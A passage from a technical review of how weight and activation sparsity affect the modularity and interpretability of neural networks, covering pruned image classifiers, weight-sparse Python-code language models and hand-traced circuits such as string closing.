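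*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference, in recurrent networks of 312 units trained on three decision tasks. Some networks used the positions of real neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and some took their initial weights from the recorded activity of those neurons. Plain L1 networks had a $Q$ of about 0.1, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the most modular variants. Searching for the best grouping gives even a random network a $Q$ above zero, so 0.1 may be little more than chance.

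But the L1 networks had barely learned. They scored about 50% on two tasks that each had two possible answers, and 62.5% on the navigation task. Shakiba and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient for every variant, although multiplying the weights by distance or communicability changes the penalty's strength. The variant closest to Achterberg and colleagues' design did no better than the L1 networks on any task, while Sheeran and colleagues had trained such networks to more than 90% on the navigation task. The penalty was probably too strong for several variants, including the L1 baseline.

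The results also suggest that penalising length alone is not enough to produce strong modularity. The most modular variants all combined real positions with a penalty on communicability. Another variant penalised length and pushed the overall distribution of communicability to match that of the mouse's neurons. It reached 98.5% on the navigation task and had low entropy, but its modularity was much weaker.

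| Study | How modularity was calculated | Plain L1 | With a length cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran and colleagues | Directed connections, many penalty strengths | Rises during training | Rises further |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Weighted connections, several penalty strengths | Peaks before the strongest penalty | Keeps rising |
| Shakiba and colleagues | Strongest 10% of connections, all counted equally, one penalty strength | About 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 at best |

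All three studies report that penalties involving length can make a network more modular than plain L1 does, but their results differ on how modular an L1 network becomes. Their values of $Q$ aren't comparable. Keeping only the strongest 10% of connections removes the weak links between groups, and counting the remaining connections equally ignores differences in their strength.

The entropies are even less comparable. Sheeran and colleagues, like Mészáros and colleagues, measure how evenly the total weight is shared among connections. Shakiba and colleagues measure how widely the weights' values vary. If every weight were the same, entropy would be highest by the first definition and lowest by the second. This may be why one of Shakiba and colleagues' most modular variants, which had a spatial penalty, also had high entropy, contrary to the pattern Sheeran and colleagues found.

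Sparsity probably produces some of the modularity, and length penalties add to it. This fits what Filan and colleagues found earlier, that image classifiers pruned after L1 training were no easier to divide into modules than their shuffled copies. It is less certain that the added modules are more useful to a reader. Soligo and colleagues disabled modules only in agents trained with a length penalty, so their interventions don't show whether the modules of a plain L1 network would have controlled the agent's moves as cleanly.

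## Whether pruning makes the units of an image network easier to name

A network without clear modules might still be readable if a person can name what its individual units respond to. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning an image classifier makes more of its units nameable. They found that the number of nameable units stayed about the same until so few weights were left that accuracy fell too.

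### Matching units to concepts

Frankle and Bau used network dissection, a method from Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* (2017). It compares the parts of an image that activate a unit with the parts that people have labelled with a concept. The labels come from Broden, an image collection that covers more than a thousand colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.

A convolutional unit's outputs at all the positions in an image form a coarse map. For each unit, the method works as follows:

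1. Find the threshold that the unit's output exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the Broden images.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the active region, $M$.
3. Compare the active region with the pixels labelled with each concept, $L$, by dividing their overlap by their combined area, summed over the images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

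4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, if that score exceeds a cut-off. Bau and colleagues used 0.04, and Frankle and Bau used 0.05.

Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, dogs cover 10,000 pixels, and 750 pixels are in both groups. The score is 750/(5,000 + 10,000 − 750), or 5.3%. The unit counts as a dog detector, although 85% of the pixels it is active on are outside the dogs.

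*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low, and points out that only a small fraction of units pass it even in the network with the most nameable units. A low cut-off is partly justified, because a unit active on 0.5% of pixels can't score well on a common concept. If the concept covers 10% of the pixels, a unit active only inside it scores 0.5/10, or 5%. A more serious criticism is that the method doesn't test whether the network uses the unit to detect the concept, which would require ablating the unit.

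Bau and colleagues had human raters check their automatic labels. For the nameable units in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

They also replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained exactly the same information, so the network could classify images just as well, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Two equally accurate networks can therefore differ greatly in how many of their units can be named, so pruning could in principle change that number without changing accuracy.

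### Pruning ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau considered three possibilities. Pruning might make more units nameable if the unnecessary weights had obscured a simpler function. It might make fewer units nameable if the smaller network had to compress its concepts. Or it might have no effect until it lowered accuracy.

The experiment used three ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet from different initial weights. Iterative magnitude pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round. Network dissection was then used to test which of the 2,048 units in the final group of layers matched a concept. Pruning removed connections but no units, so the number of units available to match a concept stayed constant.

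They write in their method description that they removed the weights with the *highest* magnitudes. This is almost certainly a slip. The method in the earlier papers they cite removes the smallest weights, and they call their own method magnitude pruning in the conclusion. Removing the largest weights would also be very unlikely to leave accuracy intact for eight rounds.

| Weights left | Accuracy | Units that match a concept |
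|---|---|---|
| 100% to 16.8% | Same as before pruning | About the same number |
| About 10% | One percentage point lower | Slightly fewer |
| Less than 10% | Falls more steeply | Number keeps falling |

The results support the third possibility. Frankle and Bau also state that "pruning does not cause interpretability to improve either". When the number of matched concepts fell, objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts.

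Individual units can change even when the total stays stable. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had matched a concept in the original network still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same concept. So only about 56% of the original labels were still correct, and anyone who had labelled the original network would have to check the labels again after pruning.

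ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so its units already had local receptive fields before any pruning. Frankle and Bau pruned it after training, although they retrained it from an early point after each round. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a fully connected network is pruned during training. In Pellegrini and Biroli's fully connected network, pruning produced local masks that the dense network did not have.

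Network dissection also doesn't measure a unit's connections. A unit with a tenth of its original inputs may be easier to trace back through the network, but its score stays the same if it responds to the same image regions.

### Later tests of units and circuits

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, also found no clear benefit, using GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, and a different score. Their score measures whether the images that most and least activate a unit would help an observer predict its response to other images. Its correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092. Some networks that were right about 0.1% of the time still scored highly, perhaps because a unit that responds to one colour is easy to predict even if the network can't classify anything. A high score therefore does not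 mean that the units help the network make correct decisions.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained model and retrained the rest. Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy in the same way to separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining.

Retraining alone made single units worse at separating one class from the others, and pruning recovered part of this loss. The pruned model's units were still worse at this than the original model's, so without this control, pruning would have seemed harmful.

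Zhang also measured a circuit for each of 100 classes, a small set of units and other internal values that reproduces the model's decisions about that class. In the dense model, a circuit contained 15.0% of these units and values on average. In the models pruned with Zhang's main method, circuits that matched their model equally well were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. They contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

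The weights did become more modular. At 70% sparsity, the gap in n-cut between the model and its shuffled copies doubled from 0.27 to 0.54. This supports the earlier evidence that clusters in the weights don't necessarily correspond to simpler computations.

Gao and colleagues kept the weights of language models sparse during training and found circuits with roughly one-sixteenth as many connections. Zhang pruned a finished model and counted units instead, so the two results don't contradict each other.

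### Predictions that change while accuracy holds

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that a pruned classifier often behaves differently from the dense version, even when their accuracy is nearly the same. They pruned networks gradually during training with Zhu and Gupta's method, and trained 30 ResNet-50 networks at each level of sparsity.

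For each of ImageNet's roughly 50,000 test images, they compared the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks with that of the 30 dense ones. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning identified exemplar. They also counted the classes, out of 1,000, whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Images with a changed prediction | Classes significantly affected |
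|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| None, but weights stored with 16 bits instead of 32 | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |

The last row suggests that the changes at 30% sparsity are mostly noise. Storing the weights less precisely hardly affected accuracy, yet it changed more predictions than removing 30% of the weights did. If 16 of 30 dense networks predict one label and 14 predict another, the most common prediction changes when only two networks switch. With a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would also appear affected by chance alone. But at 70% and 90% sparsity, both counts are far too high for noise to explain.

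The changed images were harder to classify even before pruning. Dense networks correctly classified 39.8% of the images that changed at 90% sparsity, compared with 76.8% of all test images. In a separate check, 85 people examined 1,230 images without knowing which had changed. They judged that 43.6% of the changed images and 8.9% of the others required a choice between very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab. Changed images were also more likely to contain several objects or have a wrong or inadequate label.

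Pruned networks were also less accurate on damaged images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3% on images with one kind of random noise, but only from 69.5% to 64.1% on images with altered brightness. Accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor predictor of how a heavily pruned network will behave in other conditions. *As easy as PIE* (2025) extends the study of changed predictions to language models.

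Zhang partly explained why pruning lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. Zhang removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights without retraining, then restored the removed weights that lay inside a class's circuit in the dense model. Across all classes, this reversed most of the damage, and far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did. Classes with larger circuits in the dense model also lost more accuracy, so circuit size gives some advance indication of which classes pruning will harm.

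### Explanations of pruned classifiers

Researchers have also tested whether pruning improves heat maps of the image regions that influenced a network's decision. In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) trained VGG-16 to recognise ten kinds of object, pruned its convolutional layers, and asked online workers to judge the maps.

In one experiment, workers saw maps from two versions of the network and rated which seemed more reasonable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average preference for any pruned version over the unpruned one was below 0.03. Agreement among the workers was also very low, at 0.086 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement.

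In the other experiment, workers saw only the 10% of pixels with the highest importance in the map and had to name the object. Five workers judged each of the 2,500 images.

| Share of weights left in the pruned layers | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 85.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.4% |
| 1/4 | 82.1% |
| 1/8 | 81.2% |
| 1/32 | 81.3% |

Merkle and colleagues describe removing half the weights as a "sweet spot" that improves both accuracy and explanations. The workers' gain of about half a percentage point is too small to be convincing, especially since the effect varied so much between objects. When half the weights were removed, the workers' accuracy rose from 90.0% to 95.2% for dogs but fell from 88.0% to 80.4% for parachutes. The decline with heavier pruning is clearer. Even so, a map that shows a recognisable object isn't necessarily a good explanation, because if a network relies on the background,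 an accurate map should show the background.

Newer studies give mixed results. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18 on the same ten kinds of object. Removing 10% to 30% of the weights made the maps look more focused on the object. They also extracted groups of image patches that the network represents similarly. For parachutes, these groups began to mix unrelated things when 30% of the weights were removed, and by 70% most were mixed or irrelevant, although overall accuracy had hardly changed. Other objects might have done better, because they examined this in detail only for parachutes, whose maps were among those that worsened most in Merkle and colleagues' experiment.

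*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of each map fell inside the outline of the object. ResNet-18 improved in both accuracy and this measure at 15% sparsity, and ResNet-50 did so at about 26%, but one of the two vision transformers tested did not improve in both at any sparsity. *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations* (Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues) examined networks that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling objects and estimating depth. Removing up to about 90% of individual weights had little effect on how faithfully the maps reflected the network's behaviour. Removing whole groups of weights did more harm at high sparsity, but the study tested this in different networks.

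Suwal et al. and Demetriou et al. both tested faithfulness by removing the parts of an image that the map ranked most important first and measuring how quickly the network's output changed. A faster change is supposed to mean a better map. In Suwal et al.'s experiment, pruned networks usually did better on this test. But Zhang found that pruned vision transformers lose confidence faster even when pixels are removed in random order. A better score after pruning may therefore only mean that the network has become more sensitive to missing pixels.

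## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a much smaller fraction than in the pruned image classifiers. They hoped this would discourage superposition. They released the work in November 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### The parts of a transformer

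A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of text. Gao and colleagues' models predict Python code, using a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and up to 256 tokens of context. They are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token in the text. Each position in this list is called a residual channel, and most of the models have 2,048 channels. The models usually have eight layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block that read from the channels and add their results back.

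The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small fully connected network with one hidden layer, and it processes each token separately. Its hidden units are called MLP neurons.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, and gives more weight to tokens that match well. If two tokens have match scores of 2 and 0, the head gives them weights of about 88% and 12%. It then adds up their values using these weights and writes the result to the current token's channels. To close a string in Python, for example, a head can find the opening quotation mark and copy its type, single or double, to the end of the string.

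A transformer differs from a plain fully connected network because how strongly one token influences another depends on the text, and the same weights apply at every position. But the matrices that turn channels into queries, keys, values and neurons start dense, with a weight for every possible connection. Gao and colleagues made all of these matrices sparse, along with the biases and the matrices that convert tokens into channels and back.

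The researchers deliberately left one part dense, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers (about 4.2 million) that adjusts the prediction according to the latest token alone. A person can read each entry as the tendency of one token to follow another, and the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs.

### The training step

Each training step works as follows:

1. Measure the loss on a batch of text and compute the gradient for every weight, including those at zero.
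2. Scale the gradient down if its typical size (its root mean square) exceeds 1. This is called clipping.
3. Update every weight with AdamW, a common version of gradient descent that uses running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares.
4. In each matrix, keep a set share of the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

The running averages help zeroed weights return. A zeroed weight still has to overtake the smallest surviving weight in a single update, but its average gradient is not reset, so the average builds up while the weight stays at zero. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, the average reaches 10% of a steady gradient's size after one step and 65% after ten. A connection that would help on many consecutive batches therefore has a better chance of returning than one that would help on only one.

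The share of weights that survives falls linearly from 100% to its target over the first half of training. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues found it better to spread the fall over the first 80%. They also multiply the learning rate by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the current number of nonzero weights, because sparser models need larger steps. For a target of 1 in 1,000, this gives:

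| Share of the shrinking period elapsed | Weights left | Learning rate relative to the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10% | 3.1 times |
| 98% | 2.1% | 6.9 times |
| 100% | 0.1% | 31.6 times |

The usual learning-rate warm-up and decay apply on top of these factors. Most of the increase comes at the very end of the shrinking period, when the model loses most of its few remaining connections. Without this adjustment, shrinking the model gradually had no benefit. This may be because a small learning rate would make the jump from zero too short for removed weights to return, so the early choices of which weights to remove would become permanent.

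Gao and colleagues found gradient clipping essential for stable training. Without it, one unusual batch could presumably make many zeroed weights larger in magnitude than the surviving ones, replacing much of the mask at once.

Step 4 also has an exception to protect neurons from dying. A dead neuron contributes nothing to the model, for example because it has lost its connections. The exception avoids zeroing a weight if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four connections. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use it again. It makes the loss worse, and it may keep irrelevant neurons alive, which could make randomly chosen neurons look less interpretable.

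A bug made the token matrices and biases go from dense to sparse within a small number of steps in the middle of training. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse, so Gao and colleagues left it in. They also tried a modified version of Louizos and colleagues' learned gates on a small language task. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, which agrees with what Gale and colleagues found for translation.

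### Measuring the smallest circuit

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable is a set or a string, because the code should continue with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string. In a third, it must close a list with one or two brackets, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

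For each task, the researchers look for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. Its nodes are MLP neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. A circuit in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to another has three nodes and two edges.

The search freezes the model and then works as follows:

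1. Give every node a trainable number between −1 and 1. Keep the node if the number is positive. Otherwise, fix the node's output at its average over the training text.
2. Train these numbers to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node that remains. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15.
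4. Count the edges between the remaining nodes.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A model that gave each of the two answers a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

The final score is the geometric mean of the edge counts across the 20 tasks, so that a few large circuits don't dominate it. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

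The score depends on how well the search works. Gao and colleagues tuned the search separately for every model and task, with 256 trials each, and the first trials generally gave poor results. The search still left some unnecessary nodes, and it penalises nodes although the score counts edges. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that training a mask usually finds sparser circuits than other methods, but that the result can vary by chance and with settings such as the learning rate.

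### Sixteen times fewer connections

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average across the tasks, and the gap was similar whatever task loss the researchers required. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the model depends on those nodes.

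Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from counting edges rather than units. If ten channels in a circuit feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have only ten with the same number of units. This happened in Zhang's pruned vision transformers, whose circuits had far fewer weights but slightly more units.

An independent replication suggests that the counting method does not fully explain why sparse models have smaller circuits. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on the two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun to match a name. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference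 was smaller. Drori also argues that a small circuit can misrepresent how the whole model works, so researchers should not aim for small circuits alone.

The size of a circuit also depends on which parts one counts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in an ordinary dense language model. But in a dense model, each of those neurons has a weight from and to every residual channel. Gao and colleagues' count includes such connections, so it is closer to the amount a person would have to read. It doesn't measure whether the connections make sense, and Gao and colleagues had to trace three of the circuits by hand to find out.

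### Capability, width and sparsity

If the number of channels and neurons stays the same, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting code.

When Gao and colleagues increased the width but kept the number of nonzero weights constant, the model predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. Both can improve because the wider model can represent everything the narrower one can, and more, while each unit has fewer connections to explain. For example, if a matrix with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 10,000 nonzero weights doubles in both dimensions, the average number of nonzero weights per output falls from ten to five, while the number of possible positions for them rises from one million to four million.

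Training on more text improved the model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger, even when the number of weights stayed the same.

As another measure of interpretability, Gao and colleagues tested whether a person could describe each node in a circuit as simply on or off. They replaced every node's output with one of two values. If the task loss stays low, there is no need to explain how strongly each node is active. Wider models tended to do better on this test, and also tended to have smaller circuits. At a given width, however, models with more nonzero weights generally did better, even though their circuits were larger. The results were noisy, but a model with very few connections may have to store more information in the strength of each signal. One node in the bracket circuit, for example, has three levels of activity, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside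 a nested list.

In a later variant, Drori combined a sparse core with a dense output stage, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a study of whether each weight can be explained separately. This recovered some of the capability lost when the whole model is sparse, but presumably makes the output stage harder to interpret.

### The cost of training

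Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, although nearly all their weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to use.

One reason is that graphics processors multiply matrices in large solid blocks. On the H100, a processor common in AI training, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered, each block is mostly zeros, and most of the processor's work goes into moving and multiplying them. Software designed for scattered weights has to use the slower units, so it is worthwhile only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero.

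Training also takes extra computation and memory because zeroed weights must be able to become nonzero again. The processor has to compute a gradient and store two running averages for every possible weight. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, training a model with 10 million nonzero weights means doing this for 10 billion. Gao and colleagues tried storing the averages for only the most important weights, but this always made training noticeably worse.

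Starting dense also takes a lot of compute. The researchers report that removing weights gradually over a large part of training helps substantially, but schedules that removed most weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. If that holds for larger models, a long dense phase may not be necessary, though each step would still need gradients for all the connections. Even with a similar loss, the circuits may not be as small.

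Many neurons still die during training and waste computation, even though each keeps at least four connections. Gao and colleagues think better ways of restarting them would help. They have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they doubt anyone will ever train the most capable models this way.

Gao considers the need to train a new model a drawback of the method, not its purpose. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he says he accepts this drawback because the method makes the circuits "really clean". Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to learn from it what to look for in other models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways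 to address the drawback, which are extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones.

### Bridges to dense models

For the first of these, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connected the two with a bridge before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's channels to the sparse model's, and a decoder, which maps them back. The encoder is a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is only a matrix.

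Training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary loss:

- The translation loss is low if each bridge accurately predicts one model's channels from the other's.
- The dense-to-sparse loss starts a prediction in the dense model, crosses a bridge, and finishes in the sparse model. It is low if the result matches what the dense model would have predicted alone.
- The sparse-to-dense loss does the same in the other direction.

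The last two terms push each part of the sparse model to do what the corresponding part of the dense model does. Without them, the sparse model could represent the same information as the dense one but use it differently. A model with four layers has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model computes each block, but training covers only the combinations that switch models once.

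If the two models correspond, changing a readable channel in the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense one. Gao and colleagues tested this on four-layer models, using a channel whose sign depended on whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they computed how the channel would change if the mark were single, and translated that change through the bridge. As they applied more of the translated change to the dense model, the probability of a single closing quotation mark rose steeply.

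The second test used a channel that separates lines of code that should end in a colon, such as `while True`, from other lines. Moving this channel towards its `while True` value when the dense model was given a line ending in `return True` made the model more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

These two cases used hand-picked channels, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results show that a direction found in a sparse model can control the dense one, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps, because many internal changes could make a single quotation mark more likely. The tokens that sparse models predict poorly are also largely the same ones that dense models predict poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random starts. This is some indirect evidence that sparse and dense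 models work similarly, though two models can make the same errors for different reasons.

### Sparse weights or sparse activations

The smaller circuits may not come from sparse weights alone, because Gao and colleagues also limited the activations. In most places in the model, they kept only the largest quarter of the values by magnitude for each token and set the rest to zero.

If a unit is active for only a few tokens, a person can look at those tokens and try to name what they have in common, though the unit may still have thousands of connections. Limiting the number of weights instead makes it possible to follow each connection to the next unit, but even a unit with four connections can respond to unrelated things.

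To separate the effects, Gao and colleagues changed the number of nonzero weights, the width and the activation limit one at a time. Sparse weights with some activation sparsity gave a better tradeoff between capability and circuit size than sparse weights alone, but too much activation sparsity made the tradeoff worse. Reducing the number of nonzero weights while holding the width and activation limit constant still made circuits smaller, but it also reduced capability. Sparse weights therefore have a separate effect, but the sixteenfold difference measures it only if the dense model had the same activation limit.

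Sparse weights seem to make activations sparser as well. Gao and colleagues limited how many values each block could read or write, but not how many residual channels could be nonzero. As they removed more weights, the kurtosis of the channels rose, meaning that more of their values were close to zero and a few were large. Sparse weights also allowed more units to be active at once before the units began to respond to unrelated things.

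Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested a language model with sparse activations but ordinary dense weights. It has five layers, 256 residual channels and 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, and only the eight most active neurons in each block can respond to a token. Korznikov and colleagues trained it on short children's stories written by GPT-4.

They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe what each of 100 randomly chosen neurons responds to. It then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

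| Network | Neurons in each MLP block | Active neurons per block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse network | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse network | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse activations | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width explains only a small part of the improvement, so most of it comes from the activation limit. Units can evidently become much easier to name without sparse weights.

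The cost was also more modest. The sparse network needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense one with the same loss. Across 35 networks, the loss closely followed

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons in a block divided by the number of channels, and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the block about 2.3 times as wide cancels this out. There is a limit to how far this can go, because wide blocks with few active neurons also have more dead ones. At 16,384 neurons with eight active, 22.9% were dead, compared with 3.5% in the network that Korznikov and colleagues chose. All of these networks are tiny, so the formula may not hold for larger ones.

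Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the expected next word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12. But each of these circuits explains only one prompt, whereas a circuit in Gao and colleagues' models has to work for a whole task. The search also starts with few candidates, because at most 400 of the network's 40,960 neurons can be active in a ten-token prompt. Each neuron has 512 weights, one from and one to each of the 256 channels, so understanding how twelve neurons work together would require examining 6,144 weights.

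Korznikov and colleagues also showed how such neurons could become hard to name, by training a dense block of 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse blocks. A typical neuron in the copy combined about 150 of the original neurons, and one mixed words for body parts with expressions of time. Such mixing is expected from superposition, but the experiment shows what happens when a network is compressed, and ordinary dense models may not arise in the same way.

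*Self-Ablating Transformers* reports that limiting the number of active neurons and attention units during training also made circuits more localised. So sparse activations and sparse weights can both produce smaller circuits. Limiting activations seems to take less compute to produce units that people can name, while sparse weights also leave fewer connections between those units.

### Splitting weights that are already trained

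Getting sparse connections from a trained dense model takes less compute than training a sparse model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. This inserts a row of new units between the inputs and outputs. Each new unit reads from a few inputs through $A$ and writes to a few outputs through $B$, so researchers can trace or remove it like any other unit.

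The method fixes the number of nonzero weights and chooses $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text. Small errors add up when it replaces many matrices at once, so Yan and colleagues retrain the nonzero weights and keep the rest at zero.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and compared the result with a model they trained to be sparse using a version of Gao and colleagues' method.

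| Model | Nonzero weights | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split matrices, before retraining | 26.8 million | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Split matrices, after retraining | 26.8 million | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse from training | 26.8 million | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

Splitting the matrices reached the same loss with less than 1% as much text, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. On two of four language tasks, the two models needed similar numbers of connections. On the other two, removing the circuits of the model trained to be sparse barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the search had not found parts the model needed.

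This is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' method because Yan and colleagues removed only about 68% of the weights, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models, and did not limit the activations. Their result suggests that moderately sparse weights alone may not be enough to produce clear circuits, but it doesn't show what happens at much higher sparsity.

Yan and colleagues also split a matrix exactly into two dense ones, and this version needed more connections than the sparse one to reach the same task performance. Splitting alone therefore doesn't give small circuits, although counting connections obviously favors a method that makes each unit's connections sparse. The new units are not always easy to understand. Yan and colleagues examined six of them in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, while the other two responded to grammar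 or names.

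## Reading circuits in sparse language models, and whether they match the model

A small circuit explains a model only if a person can follow it and the whole model works the same way. Gao and colleagues traced three circuits by hand in their sparse models of Python code, and used one to predict mistakes that the whole model makes. In February 2026, Drori repeated part of their work and found that the same extraction method can produce a tidy circuit that does not match the model.

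### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues extract a circuit by training an on/off mask over the model's nodes. They fix every node outside the circuit at its average output, computed over ordinary code rather than the task's prompts.

If a node usually outputs about 3, it still contributes about 3 after the method removes it from the circuit, but its output no longer depends on the prompt. The method applies the same mask to every token of every prompt.

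A pruned model often gives the right answer with far too much or too little confidence, so the method also rescales the model's final scores and adds a constant to them. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

They chose the three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes that hardly affected the loss, and checked their description of each node by changing the node's output and observing the effect.

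### Closing a string

In the simplest of the three tasks, a string opens with a single or double quotation mark and the model has to close it with the same one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the token. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
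2. Both neurons write their results to residual channels.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
4. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. It matches the key at the opening mark, so the head copies the type from there to the last token.
5. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Suppose the opening mark has a match score of 6 and each of nine other tokens has a score of 0. The head then gives the opening mark e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of its attention. If the value is +1 for a double opening mark, −1 for a single one, and 0 for every other token, the head writes about +0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines which type of mark closes the string.

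Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all kinds of code. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss even outside the task.

They also checked what the nodes do in ordinary code. The channel that carries the copied quote type is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. They picked this example because it is unusually clear. Some other nodes in the circuit also respond to things outside the task.

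### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

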